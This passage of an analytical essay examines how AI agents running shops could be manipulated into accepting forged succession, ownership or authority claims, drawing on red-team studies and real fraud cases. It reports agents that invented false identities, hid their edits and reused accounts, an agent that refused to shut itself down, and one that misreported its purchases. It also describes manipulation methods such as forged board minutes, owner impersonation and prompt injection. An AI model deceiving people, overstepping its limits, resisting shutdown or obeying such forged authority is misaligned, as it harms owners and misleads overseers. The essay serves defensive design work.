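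The draft deliberately leaves open who may declare an owner dead. It considers death certificates, trusted witnesses and "dead-man switches", which trigger if the owner stops checking in, and notes that each brings another institution into the system. It also leaves open whether an heir can refuse an agent. The paper is useful as a list of attacks that a designer should expect, but it does not indicate how likely any of them is.

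### An agent that invented people

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a real case of an agent inventing people to get past a human check. AISI was testing how well models could solve a hacking challenge. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

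In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Another agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

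AISI ran the tests under unusual conditions, with open internet access for the agents and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were sound. AISI found no resulting harm and could not tell how far the agents believed they were dealing with real people.

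The false identities were online accounts, which are far easier to create than a person who can pass a biometric check. The agent wanted approval for its code to help it finish its task, not to own anything or escape an owner. But an agent with an ordinary task could have a similar reason to invent an heir. If a platform closes the account of any customer who dies without a successor, an agent told to keep a dead customer's shop running needs a successor, and it already has the owner's letters, habits and personal details in its memory.

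The maintainer refused the code despite the apparent supporters. A member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI concluded that in several cases the attack nearly succeeded, and failed only because a person had been careful.

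## Fake acquisitions, board resolutions and authorizations

A false claimant may say that the owner sold the business, or that the company behind the agent has put him in charge. To support either claim he needs no death certificate, only a contract, board minutes or a letter of authority, which anyone with a word processor can write. In the closest recorded case, a newspaper reporter used invented company papers to overrule the agents running a vending machine.

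### The Wall Street Journal's board coup

In mid-November 2025 the Wall Street Journal agreed to let an agent called Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom. Anthropic supplied the model, a version of Claude. Andon Labs, which later opened Luna's shop, built the rest. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. It started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80 each, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine, described the three-week trial in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

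The first version of Claudius used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It stuck to its rules while only a handful of people could message it, but weakened once the Journal let nearly 70 journalists into the channel. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Then Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, all of which it gave away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red. (A PlayStation costs several times $80, so the spending limit evidently did not always hold.)

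After a week Anthropic brought in a second version that used the newer Sonnet 4.5. It also added Seymour Cash, a separate "CEO" agent that was supposed to keep Claudius in line. For a while this worked, and Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Then Long came back with a PDF that presented the business as a Delaware public-benefit corporation, a type of company that pursues a social purpose as well as profit. Its stated mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees. Long had also invented minutes of a board meeting, with people from the Slack channel as the directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's "approval authorities" and temporarily stopped all for-profit vending.

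Claudius relayed the board's decision to Seymour. Seymour hesitated and discussed it with Claudius, then accepted it, and everything in the machine was free again.

Long's papers purported to change only who could give orders, not who owned the business, and that was enough to empty the machine. The second agent, Seymour, was supposed to catch this sort of thing, but it learned of the change from Claudius, the agent it was meant to supervise. At its own offices, Anthropic found that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which it attributed to both agents running on the same model. A platform that has one agent review another's decision to accept a claimant may therefore gain little from the review.

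Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals and rules because its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up with instructions and conversation. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, added that this model had fewer guardrails than those Anthropic offers to the public, which is a reason to expect a commercial agent to do somewhat better. But an agent whose owner fell silent four months ago has had four months to accumulate text, and unless its software prunes that history well, it may do worse than Claudius did after three weeks.

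### The imposter chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent, Claudius, that accepted a change of leadership without seeing any document. Staff were voting on a name for the new CEO agent, and an employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius, without offering evidence, that their entire part of the organization had voted for this name, and then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO of the business. The people overseeing the project had to take control back from him and give it to Seymour, the CEO agent.

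If an unsupported report of a vote could do this, Long's PDF probably didn't need to look official. The two episodes are good evidence that agents built on 2025 models could mistake a claim of authority for authority, but they are much weaker evidence about theft from an absent owner. Anthropic wanted the testers to cause trouble, the sums were small, and no new defenses against manipulation had been added. Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old. The tests were gentler than a real theft in one respect, though, because the overseers were present and could reverse the result, whereas there may be nobody to reinstate Seymour if a shop's owner is in a coma.

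### A newer agent and a fake letter

A 2026 test went better for the agent. Before a conference that June, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for attendees. Andon Labs' technology runs on Claude, according to Fortune (2026). One editor had Claude write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and instructed Vendo to treat the request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it, as Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

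Vendo's refusal is encouraging but hard to interpret. The staff had also been asking for firearms and marijuana, so Vendo may have refused because of the goods even if it believed the letter. A more useful test would have combined a forged letter with a request for something the agent was allowed to provide, as Long did when she asked a vending machine for snacks.

A Fortune staffer also asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. An agent should refuse a thief who asks for this, but it would be wrong to refuse a court-appointed executor. Under the pressure of dozens of simultaneous requests, Vendo also noted that it had procured items when it hadn't. Notes like these would be unreliable evidence in a dispute about who had told an agent what.

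### Why company papers are hard to check

A fake contract for the sale of a business is harder to check than forged probate letters, which have to name a court that the platform can phone. A sale contract usually has no issuer apart from the buyer and the seller, and if the seller is absent, the platform can't ask them to confirm it. In most cases no public office keeps a copy, and contracts vary so much that an unusual one isn't suspicious. A merger is easier to check because the companies file it with the state, but a small shop is far more likely to be sold through a private purchase of its shares or assets.

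Supporting evidence helps only somewhat. A notary's seal proves little until the platform contacts the notary, as Findley's forged Graceland papers showed. A bank can confirm that the claimant paid the seller, but not what the payment was for.

Board resolutions have a different weakness. When an outsider wants proof of one, an officer of the same company certifies that the copy is accurate. This works well if the outsider already knows who the officers are, but a false claimant's resolution may replace them, and the person who certifies it may be someone it has just appointed. If a platform then writes to the address on the new letterhead, whoever controls that address will confirm the claim. Asking the directors named in Long's minutes might not have helped either, because they were Slack users who stood to get free snacks.

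To avoid this circularity, the platform needs a source that the claimant does not control. Two obvious candidates are its own records of who the customer was before the dispute and the public register of companies. The next two cases involve a company that ignored its own records and a group of men who corrupted the register.

### The forged letter that moved sex.com

In 1994 Gary Kremen registered sex.com for free by emailing Network Solutions, then the only registrar for .com names. He put the name under his business, Online Classifieds, and listed himself as the contact. Stephen Cohen, who was in prison at the time for impersonating a bankruptcy lawyer, wanted it too. Judge Alex Kozinski tells the story in *Kremen v. Network Solutions, Inc.* (2003), a federal appeals court opinion.

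After his release, Cohen sent Network Solutions a letter he had supposedly received from Online Classifieds. In it, the company's president wrote that the company had dismissed Kremen but had never changed its contact, and that the board had now decided to abandon sex.com. She authorized the registrar to transfer the name to Cohen's corporation. She added that she was writing through Cohen because the company had no direct connection to the internet, an implausible claim given the company's name. The letter was signed "Sharon Dimmick". The real Dimmick was Kremen's housemate, and Cohen had misspelled her name in the signature.

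Network Solutions transferred the name without trying to contact Kremen. When he got in touch some time later, it told him it was too late to undo the transfer. Cohen built a lucrative pornography business on the site.

One message to the contact on file would probably have exposed the fraud. The invented dismissal made that message seem pointless, much as Long's minutes suspended Seymour before he could object. A platform should be wary of any document claiming that the person best placed to contradict it has lost their authority. But the check would have helped Kremen only because he was available to answer. If he had been dead or too ill to reply, Network Solutions would have had to notice the flaws in the letter or find someone else at Online Classifieds.

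A court later ruled the letter a forgery, gave Kremen his domain name back and ordered Cohen to pay him $65 million, including $25 million in punitive damages. Cohen wired large sums to offshore accounts, ignored the court's orders and was still at large in 2003, so Kremen tried to recover his losses from Network Solutions. The appeals court held that a domain name is property and that a registrar can be liable for giving it away, even if the registrar was not careless. It also thought a jury could reasonably find that Network Solutions had been careless. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the company had to pay.

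Kozinski compared the transfer to a corporation's giving away someone's shares because of a forged letter. In California, an agent's true owner might make the same argument against a platform that wrongly handed the agent over. Under the court's test, something is property if it is precisely defined, if someone can control it exclusively, and if the owner has a legitimate claim to do so. A hosting account with money in it fits this description fairly well. The platform's terms of service are a harder problem, because they may describe the account as a mere license or limit what the platform owes. Kremen faced no such terms, because he had paid nothing for the name and the court found that he had no contract with the registrar.

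### Hijacked shell companies

Kremen noticed his loss because he cared about the name, but in a more recent American case, three men chose companies that nobody seemed to be running. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2021), filed in court by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, Mark Miller, Saeid Jaberian and Christopher Rajkaran looked for inactive companies whose shares still traded, usually for less than a cent, and hijacked five of them between 2017 and 2019.

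One was Digitiliti, a defunct Delaware company with which Miller had no connection. In September 2017 he sent the SEC a forged resignation letter from the real chief executive, with a form requesting the codes companies use to file documents in EDGAR, the SEC's public database. Five days later he used EDGAR to announce that he was the new president and chief executive. The week after that, he told Minnesota's company registry that he was a director.

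Miller wrote board minutes appointing Jaberian chief executive of Bell Buckle Holdings, a company Florida had dissolved. He then filed papers with Florida's registry to revive the company, which again named Jaberian, and Rajkaran paid the $2,108.75 in fees. The next day Miller and Jaberian sent the Florida paperwork to the SEC to support their request for EDGAR codes. The state and SEC records then matched on who ran the company, but only because the same men had supplied the information for both.

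Kipf had to use a physician's login to register his own death in Hawaii, but Miller mostly had to fill in forms and pay what the companies owed. The registries, and at first the SEC, recorded what he filed without verifying it.

Miller announced himself as president of Encompass Holdings, a Nevada company, on November 2, 2017. A week later he emailed the real chief executive to propose an arrangement for taking over, and the chief executive accused him of fraud. On November 14 Miller filed a notice that he had resigned and that the chief executive was back in office, falsely implying that the chief executive had left. The correction was quick for a dispute over a company, but Miller had already sold all his shares on November 9.

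All three men later pleaded guilty to securities fraud or conspiracy to commit it. Rajkaran received 18 months in prison, Miller a year and a day, and Jaberian two years' probation, according to the SEC's *Saeid Jaberian* (2026). They had made their money by promoting the shares and selling them, since the companies had almost nothing of value.

A neglected company whose agent holds $100,000 would be a more valuable target. If a false officer of that company asked the platform for control, and the platform checked the state registry, it would find him listed. The platform would also need to check when he was added. A director's listing is good evidence of authority if it has been there for years, but one that appeared last week may be part of the fraud.

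### Identity checks on the British register

Britain has partly addressed this problem. On November 18, 2025, Companies House, which keeps the country's company register, began requiring directors to verify their identity. New directors of existing companies must now do so before they are appointed. People who were already directors had up to a year, depending on when their company's annual confirmation statement fell due.

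A year later, Companies House had verified more than 12 million appointments and corrected over 75,000 pieces of personal data, according to its *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). Salvador reports in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026) that on November 11, 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statements and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement.

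The British identity check makes it much harder to register an invented director or use a stranger's name. But it only confirms who a new director is, not whether the company appointed him. Miller put himself, his brothers and Jaberian on the American registers, and all of them could presumably have proved who they were. The British rule would have forced them to leave verified names. That should deter some thieves, though the SEC found these three without verified names.

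Enforcement has been light so far. In September 2026 a London court fined three directors in the first convictions that the Insolvency Service, a government agency, obtained under the new rules. One of them, Jill White, had taken part in board decisions and signed company accounts without verifying her identity. She complied about nine months after her deadline and was fined £166, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). The fines were for missing a deadline, and stealing a company would bring far more serious charges. Still, the case shows that an unverified director could keep acting as one for months.

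Companies House also plans to put a note on the public register when someone has missed the legal deadline for verification. A platform checking that person's authority could then see that nobody has verified them. Thieves could also use these notes to find companies to target, because a director who ignores a year of reminders may well be dead, ill or no longer interested.

The people who submit the filings are another weak point. Companies House had planned to require third parties to register as authorized providers before filing on a company's behalf, but it postponed this until at least November 2026, according to the law firm Knights.

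The register's software also had a flaw. On March 13, 2026, Companies House learned that a user logged in to WebFiling, its online filing service, could change some of another company's details without that company's consent. *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking* (Neidle, 2026) made the problem public the same day. Companies House closed the service that afternoon and reopened it the following Monday. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the flaw came from an October 2025 update that was itself part of the reforms. The firm warned that users may have been able to file a change of director on another company's record. For about five months, then, an outsider may have been able to install a false director without forging a resignation or minutes. If a claimant first appeared on the register during those months, a platform would do well to check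 with the previous directors.

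## Why an agent judges such documents badly

Suppose the shop's agent receives letters from a probate court that name the owner's brother as her personal representative. The agent can read them, compare them with what it knows about her and question the sender. The argument against letting it decide alone whether to obey him has five premises. The claimant may control every channel through which the agent hears about the claim. Forged papers look much like genuine ones to a model. The agent's knowledge of who owns it is fragile. Persistent pressure can eventually get an agent to comply, and an absent owner can't intervene. A second agent built on the same model is likely to make the same mistakes.

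Much of the direct evidence comes from *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate six OpenClaw agents, each with its own files and access to Discord, a chat service. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, not measuring how often attacks succeed. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice by letting untrusted people message the agents directly. The study is therefore good evidence that certain failures can happen, but not that they are common in well-configured agents.

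### The claimant may control the channel

The brother's letters arrive as an email attachment. The sender chose the attachment, the story that goes with it and probably the phone number printed under the court's name. If the agent asks for more proof, the same sender will supply it.

The design of language models makes this worse, because a model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's email and the contents of an attachment as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts to obey. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions into material the model reads, a technique called *prompt injection*. *Agents of Chaos* treats prompt injection as a structural feature of these agents rather than a fixable bug.

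Even the agent's own notes may link to text that the claimant controls. In the study, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher later added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, and Ash removed people from the server.

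An agent with a browser could find the court's website and ask the clerk to confirm that the court issued the document. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) suggests this kind of check for official notices. The argument here therefore applies only to agents that decide from what the claimant sends them. But an agent set up to run a shop may have no way to phone anyone, and a clerk may not answer questions from a program. A private contract for the sale of a business has no issuer to confirm it.

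### Forged papers look much like genuine ones

In *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026) tested how well nine models distinguish forged identity cards from genuine ones. They made 140 forged cards with AI editing tools, printed them on plastic and photographed them with four devices, which gave 560 images. Another 136 images showed genuine cards. Four of the nine were general-purpose models of the kind that run agents, and each of these gave a verdict and a confidence level for every image.

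| Model | Forged cards accepted | Genuine cards rejected | Genuine cards rejected when only 1% of forgeries get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37% | 6% | 78% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37% | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 18% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 3% | 100% |

The last column shows that all nine models, including the specialist detectors, rejected more than 70% of the genuine cards when they were set to require more confidence before accepting one. A platform that used one of them with this stricter setting would turn away most real heirs.

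The documents tested were identity cards, not court letters or contracts, and the general-purpose models date from 2025. Four photographs of one card are also not four independent tests, so Das and colleagues present the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how the models would perform in real use.

Sometimes a forger needs to change only a date or a number on a genuine document. For *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI tools to alter one number in each of 4,061 images of real receipts and forms. The altered area was typically less than 1% of the picture. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine document, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.509. TruFor, a specialist program that scores 0.96 on an older set of doctored images, scored 0.751. TruFor's score is well above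 chance and GPT-4o is a model from 2024, so Wu and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that automated detectors can't tell the altered values from real ones.

*When the Forger Is the Judge*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested a newer model, GPT-Image-2, on more than 3,000 forgeries it had made. The model classified nearly 85% of them as genuine, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. More detailed prompts made its judgments worse.

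AI-made documents seem harder to detect than other AI-made pictures. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, took 545 photographs of documents and 545 of ordinary scenes and made AI versions of both with the same tools. They set six detectors to accept 95% of the genuine images. The best detector caught 73% of the AI-made scenes but only 59% of the AI-made documents. One reason is that a document is mostly blank, and the blank areas contain few traces of the AI's work. Training a detector on documents only partly closed the gap.

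Newer models may soon weaken this premise. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) reports two rounds of tests. In June 2026, none of 14 models clearly beat people in their twenties at telling real portraits from AI-made ones. Four weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of five new releases tested, scored 92.8%, against 88.5% for people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught every AI-made face but called 23% of the real photographs fake.

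Results on portraits may not apply to court papers. About a quarter of the answers across all 19 models also changed at least once over six runs with different practice examples. Still, if models can improve this much in four weeks, results from 2025 models are a poor guide to how well an agent will read documents in 2027.

An owner can't solve the problem just by telling the agent to check papers carefully. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tested 36 models on authentic and altered versions of well-known images. When prompted to verify an image, most of the models caught more forgeries, but 27 of them became less accurate on the authentic images. For many of the extra "fake" verdicts, the models didn't give the fact that would have shown the image to be false. An agent that responded to court papers the same way would refuse more genuine heirs as well as more thieves.

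### The agent's knowledge of its owner is fragile

An agent that is bad at spotting forgeries might compensate by knowing its owner well. Ash's owner was a researcher named Chris. On February 10, 2026, another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash flagged the requests as suspicious, refused them and told the researcher to take them to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. The attempt failed because Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which is permanent on Discord, was still the researcher's.

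The researcher next opened a new private channel, still under the name "Chris". Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation or its own warnings there. It relied on the display name and the tone of the messages and didn't check the ID. It complied with a request to shut down the system and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of the people it had dealt with. It also changed its name and accepted new instructions that reassigned administrative access. *Agents of Chaos* describes the result as a full compromise of the agent's identity and governance.

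The trick worked again nine days later. A researcher posing as Chris told Ash about an invented emergency, and Ash emailed a defamatory warning to its whole contact list.

Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. The user ID was available in both channels, but Ash checked it in only one. This is fairly easy to fix. *Agents of Chaos* suggests writing the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions, though this works only on services that provide a permanent ID.

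Accepting only the owner's ID would stop an impostor, but it does little for a succession claim. A genuine heir's account would also be new to the agent, so the agent would refuse every successor unless it made an exception for those with good papers, which it would then have to judge.

### Pressure works, and an absent owner can't stop it

Ash had published an account of its work that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained in a public channel and dismissed each remedy as inadequate. Ash offered to remove his name, then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory and showed him the changes. It next offered to delete the entire memory file, withdrew that offer, and finally agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but each time it answered the next person who wrote to it.

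After more than an hour, Chris intervened. He told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash agreed at once to stay. The owner's message ended the affair, but an owner in a coma could not have sent it. That influence also makes the owner's name worth spoofing, since a message that Ash believed came from Chris could have made it agree to leave just as quickly.

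Ash held firm on one point without any help, refusing to delete its entire memory file when Alex offered to forgive it in return. Alex also had a real grievance, because Ash had published his name. A false heir has none, but he could easily claim one. He might write that the agent is spending a dead woman's money while her family waits, and if she really is dead, that part would be true.

Persistence matters as well as emotion. Ash refused about half the time to carry out the instructions that the researcher had planted in the constitution. The researcher then reworded them, sometimes in light of what Ash had written when it refused, and eventually got Ash to comply in every case. If an agent resists 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that rejects one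 story may reject similar ones, while an attacker learns from each refusal. An owner who reads her messages would probably notice the attack long before the fiftieth attempt.

Pressure can also change how a model describes a picture. When *Mandela-Bench* added a misleading suggestion to the prompt, only 17 of the 36 models kept their verdict on at least 90% of the authentic images.

### A copy of the same model is a weak second opinion

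A platform could have a second agent review each claim, but this helps less if both agents make the same mistakes. GPT-5 accepted 37% of the forged cards. If two agents each accepted 37% independently and the platform required both to accept a claim, about 14% of forgeries would get through. If both accepted exactly the same forgeries, 37% would still get through.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, studied how much such mistakes overlap. They collected 200 authentic photographs of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as damaged goods and receipts, and made 1,200 AI-generated counterparts. Four models and 136 members of the public judged whether images were real. The models accepted every authentic photograph but caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best image generators. The models' errors were strongly correlated, even though the models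 came from three companies. Some of that correlation may be only because the best generators fooled all of them.

The people's errors were only weakly related to the models' errors. This suggests that a human reviewer who is no more accurate than a model can still be more useful than a second model, because the person will miss different forgeries.

Two other agents in *Agents of Chaos*, Doug and Mira, showed how agreement can mislead. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to a researcher named Andy. A colleague pretending to be Andy emailed them to warn that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story, then compared notes on Discord, where one called the other's matching verdict "good redundancy". To settle the matter, both relied on a single piece of evidence, a message from Andy's Discord account confirming that he was still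 himself. Neither agent pointed out that a thief who had stolen the account would have sent the same confirmation.

But agents on the same model don't always agree. When a researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira that the researcher was probing them both, and Mira said it would stop complying. The study found no lasting record of this new policy in Mira's memory files. A second copy can therefore catch something the first misses, either because its history differs or by chance. It is most likely to help if it has its own evidence, which Seymour didn't have when it learned of the Journal's board coup from Claudius.

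### Newer models refuse more attacks

The choice of model seems to matter. The worst failures in *Agents of Chaos* involved Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, while the two Claude agents immediately saw through the story about Andy's stolen accounts. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't run the same attacks on both models. The Kimi agents also resisted some attacks. Ash refused to send an email with a forged sender address, even when the researcher called this a harmless experiment. Jarvis, another Kimi agent, refused to alter a bank account number in stored emails despite repeated attempts to persuade it. In another test, an agent rejected more than 14 variations of fake system commands and authority tags.

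That last answer is encouraging, because a forged board resolution is also a fake sign of authority. But a forged court letter is much harder to reject than a fake system command, because real executors do email court letters, while nobody legitimate sends system commands as chat messages.

A test that counts only successful attacks would give a perfect score to an agent that refused everyone. Doug and Mira came close to doing so when the false Andy offered a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug replied that accepting proof under the sender's control would let the sender define what counts as proof. This reasoning is sound, but an owner who had really lost her accounts could not have regained control of her agent, and a genuine heir would face the same refusal. Neither agent seriously considered that the story might be true. Newer models may therefore yield to fewer false claims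 partly because they refuse more honest claimants, and only a test that includes honest claimants would reveal this.

### People miss forgeries too

The fact that agents judge documents badly is no reason to give the decision to a person if people do no better. In the study by Tan and colleagues, people were right 64.8% of the time, and did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. Participants in the GPT-Image-2 study identified the forged receipts and forms correctly 50.1% of the time, according to ChannelNews.

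Those were mostly ordinary people, but experience may not help much. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, hired three people who had worked in lending. Each reviewed a package of bank statements, tax forms and similar files for a supposed loan applicant. An AI agent had replaced the real account holder's name, address and identifying numbers with an invented applicant's, but had left the layout and the amounts of money unchanged. The reviewers didn't know the files were altered.

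The reviewers returned 132 judgments, and only 14 cited real evidence of forgery. In all 14, the reviewer noticed numbers that didn't match, such as an account number that changed partway through a statement. No reviewer identified a forgery by its appearance. Some thought the background of a bank statement looked inconsistent, but the genuine statement had the same shaded bands.

The study had only three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison, so it can't show how lenders perform in general or how often they would reject an honest applicant. Ren and colleagues work for Scam.ai, a company that develops products to detect document fraud, so they have an interest in showing that people miss forgeries. Ren also coauthored both studies of altered receipts and forms.

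An agent might well have done better at this task. In 78 of the judgments, the only mismatch was between one file and another, and the reviewers caught just five of these. A program can compare every number in a package, which would catch a careless forger but not one whose papers all agree, as the Graceland papers did.

These results are good evidence that having a person look at the same scan won't solve the problem, but they don't show that the agent is fit to decide. A loan officer with doubts can phone the employer or the bank, and the study didn't test what the reviewers would have found by calling.

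Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, argues that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries good enough to pass a forensic inspection. He tried several publicly available image generators and concluded that they imitate the look of an identity document but not its materials and printing methods. For example, they don't reproduce the grainy glitter of iridescent ink. His study relies on expert judgment of selected examples and reports no error rates, and he accepts that most people lack the training to see these differences.

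His conclusion is only partly reassuring for an agent. A forensic examiner can tilt a card under a lamp, but the agent may receive only a low-resolution scan. Forgers also don't need to generate a document from scratch. Das and colleagues report that the website OnlyFake sold more than 10,000 fake identity documents for about $15 each, and they describe the documents as AI-generated. Vinogradov suspects that the site mostly filled in templates based on real documents and used AI only for details such as portraits. Customers reportedly used the fakes to pass financial companies' identity checks. Many of the papers in a succession claim would be easier to imitate than a passport, since board minutes and sale contracts have no special ink.

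### What better reasoning cannot supply

Many of these weaknesses can be fixed. A better agent would check the owner's user ID in every channel, compare every number in a package, and hold its position even after the hundredth message. It would also recognize that messages from a possibly stolen account can't prove that the owner still controls it. The agent already has the facts it needs for all of these improvements.

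An agent can't tell from the documents alone whether a court really appointed the brother. Suppose he sends the agent genuine letters from an email address it has never seen. Now suppose instead that a thief sends a perfect copy of those letters, with the same covering note, from the same kind of address. The agent receives the same information in both cases. If it would accept the brother's letters 90% of the time, it would accept the thief's 90% of the time too, and it can't refuse the thief more often without refusing the brother more often. This is true of any agent, however intelligent, and of a person who sees only the scan.

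Separating instructions from other text wouldn't help an agent judge these documents. Engineers might some day build a model that never treats an attachment as an instruction, which would remove the flaw that *Agents of Chaos* calls fundamental. But the model still wouldn't have the court's files to check the document against.

Better models should catch more forgeries, because few forgeries are perfect. Cohen's letter about sex.com, for example, misspelled the name of its supposed author, which a careful reader could have noticed. But forgers can use better models too, and even a model that caught every flawed forgery would still accept flawless ones.

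Better reasoning can also help an agent decide whom to ask. It could work out that a probate court keeps a record of every appointment, that the phone number on the letters may be false, and that the court's own website is a safer source for the right one. The clerk could then look up the case and tell the brother from the thief.

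## How much a document proves and what proves more

The clerk can tell the brother from the thief because the court's record doesn't depend on anything either of them sent. A scan of the letters and a call to the clerk are both evidence of what that record contains, but the call is much stronger evidence. This is partly a matter of authority, meaning who is entitled to decide that control has passed, and partly a matter of probability.

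### Who speaks for an absent owner

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents a logic for computers that receive requests over a network. It separates who made a request from whether that person is trusted to make it. Even an authentic document may establish only who made it.

The logic is based on a relation called *speaks for*. B speaks for A if, whenever B says something, we can believe that A says it too. A program can receive messages only through a channel, such as a keyboard, a mailbox or a cryptographic key, so the shop's agent has never heard from its owner directly. It obeys messages from her mailbox because it is configured to treat the mailbox as speaking for her.

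A handoff axiom governs how somebody new can come to speak for the owner. With ⇒ for "speaks for" and ⊃ for "implies", it reads:

(A says (B ⇒ A)) ⊃ (B ⇒ A)

The agent's owner can authorize her brother to speak for her, but he can't give himself that authority by claiming to have it. Notarizing his letter would prove only that he signed it. A death registry can confirm that she died, but it has no power to choose her successor.

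Lampson and colleagues defend the axiom by pointing out that it gives B little he couldn't get by asking A to make each statement herself, "provided A is competent and accessible". An owner in a coma is neither, so the agent needs a handoff that she made earlier or one from somebody who already speaks for her. The logic allows both, because the axiom leads to a more general rule. If A′ speaks for A, and A′ says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A.

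The agent must have a reason beyond the claimant's word to believe that A′ speaks for the owner. The chain has to start from a *trust anchor*, which is a key, person or institution that the agent or platform was told to trust before any dispute arose. In the simplest system that Lampson and colleagues describe, this is a certification authority, an office that vouches for which key belongs to whom. Every computer on the network is set up with the authority's key and trusts the authority to speak for everyone. The authority signs its statements, so anyone can store them and check them later, even when the authority is offline.

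An owner could use the same method to name her brother in a signed statement that would still be readable after her death. But she should choose her trust anchors carefully, because an authority that can say who speaks for her can also take her place by vouching for a channel it controls.

Lampson and colleagues concede that their general axiom is too powerful and suggest narrower versions, in which B speaks for A only on certain subjects. The shop owner would want a narrower version, because an assistant who speaks for her on everything can hand the agent to a friend, while one who speaks for her only on restocking can only do things like order candles.

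An old statement may also be out of date, for example if the owner named her husband in 2024 and divorced him in 2025. Lampson and colleagues address this by requiring two sources to agree, a very secure one whose statements last a long time and an easily reached one whose statements soon expire. For the shop, these might be the owner's signed statement and a fresh confirmation from a court. Bucci and colleagues want owners to record their wishes in advance, with different instructions for temporary absence, impairment and permanent incapacity. Instructions that an owner gives while impaired would not override the earlier ones. This would protect her from a relative who dictates messages at her bedside, if someone can recognize when she is impaired.

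### Courts the owner never named

A court can appoint a personal representative without the owner's permission, and the appointment is valid even if the agent's settings don't mention courts. This looks like a serious objection to the idea that authority must come from the owner's own statement or from an institution the agent already trusts.

The objection is correct as a point about law. The logic only describes what a computer can conclude from its assumptions, which may be bad. If they leave out the courts, the computer will refuse a lawful executor without making a logical error. The family in Hu and Fangting's story had this problem because they held a court order but had nowhere to serve it.

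Courts should be trust anchors by default. The handoff rule then works as intended, because the court speaks for the estate and can confirm that the brother does too, so the agent can accept him. A platform would still have to work out which court has jurisdiction, because an agent that obeyed anyone claiming to be a court would be easy to fool.

Despite this objection, the scanned letters are not enough. The law gives the agent good reason to believe that the court speaks for the estate, but the agent also needs to believe that a particular message came from the court. For that, the agent or platform needs its own way of reaching the court.

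### What passing a check is worth

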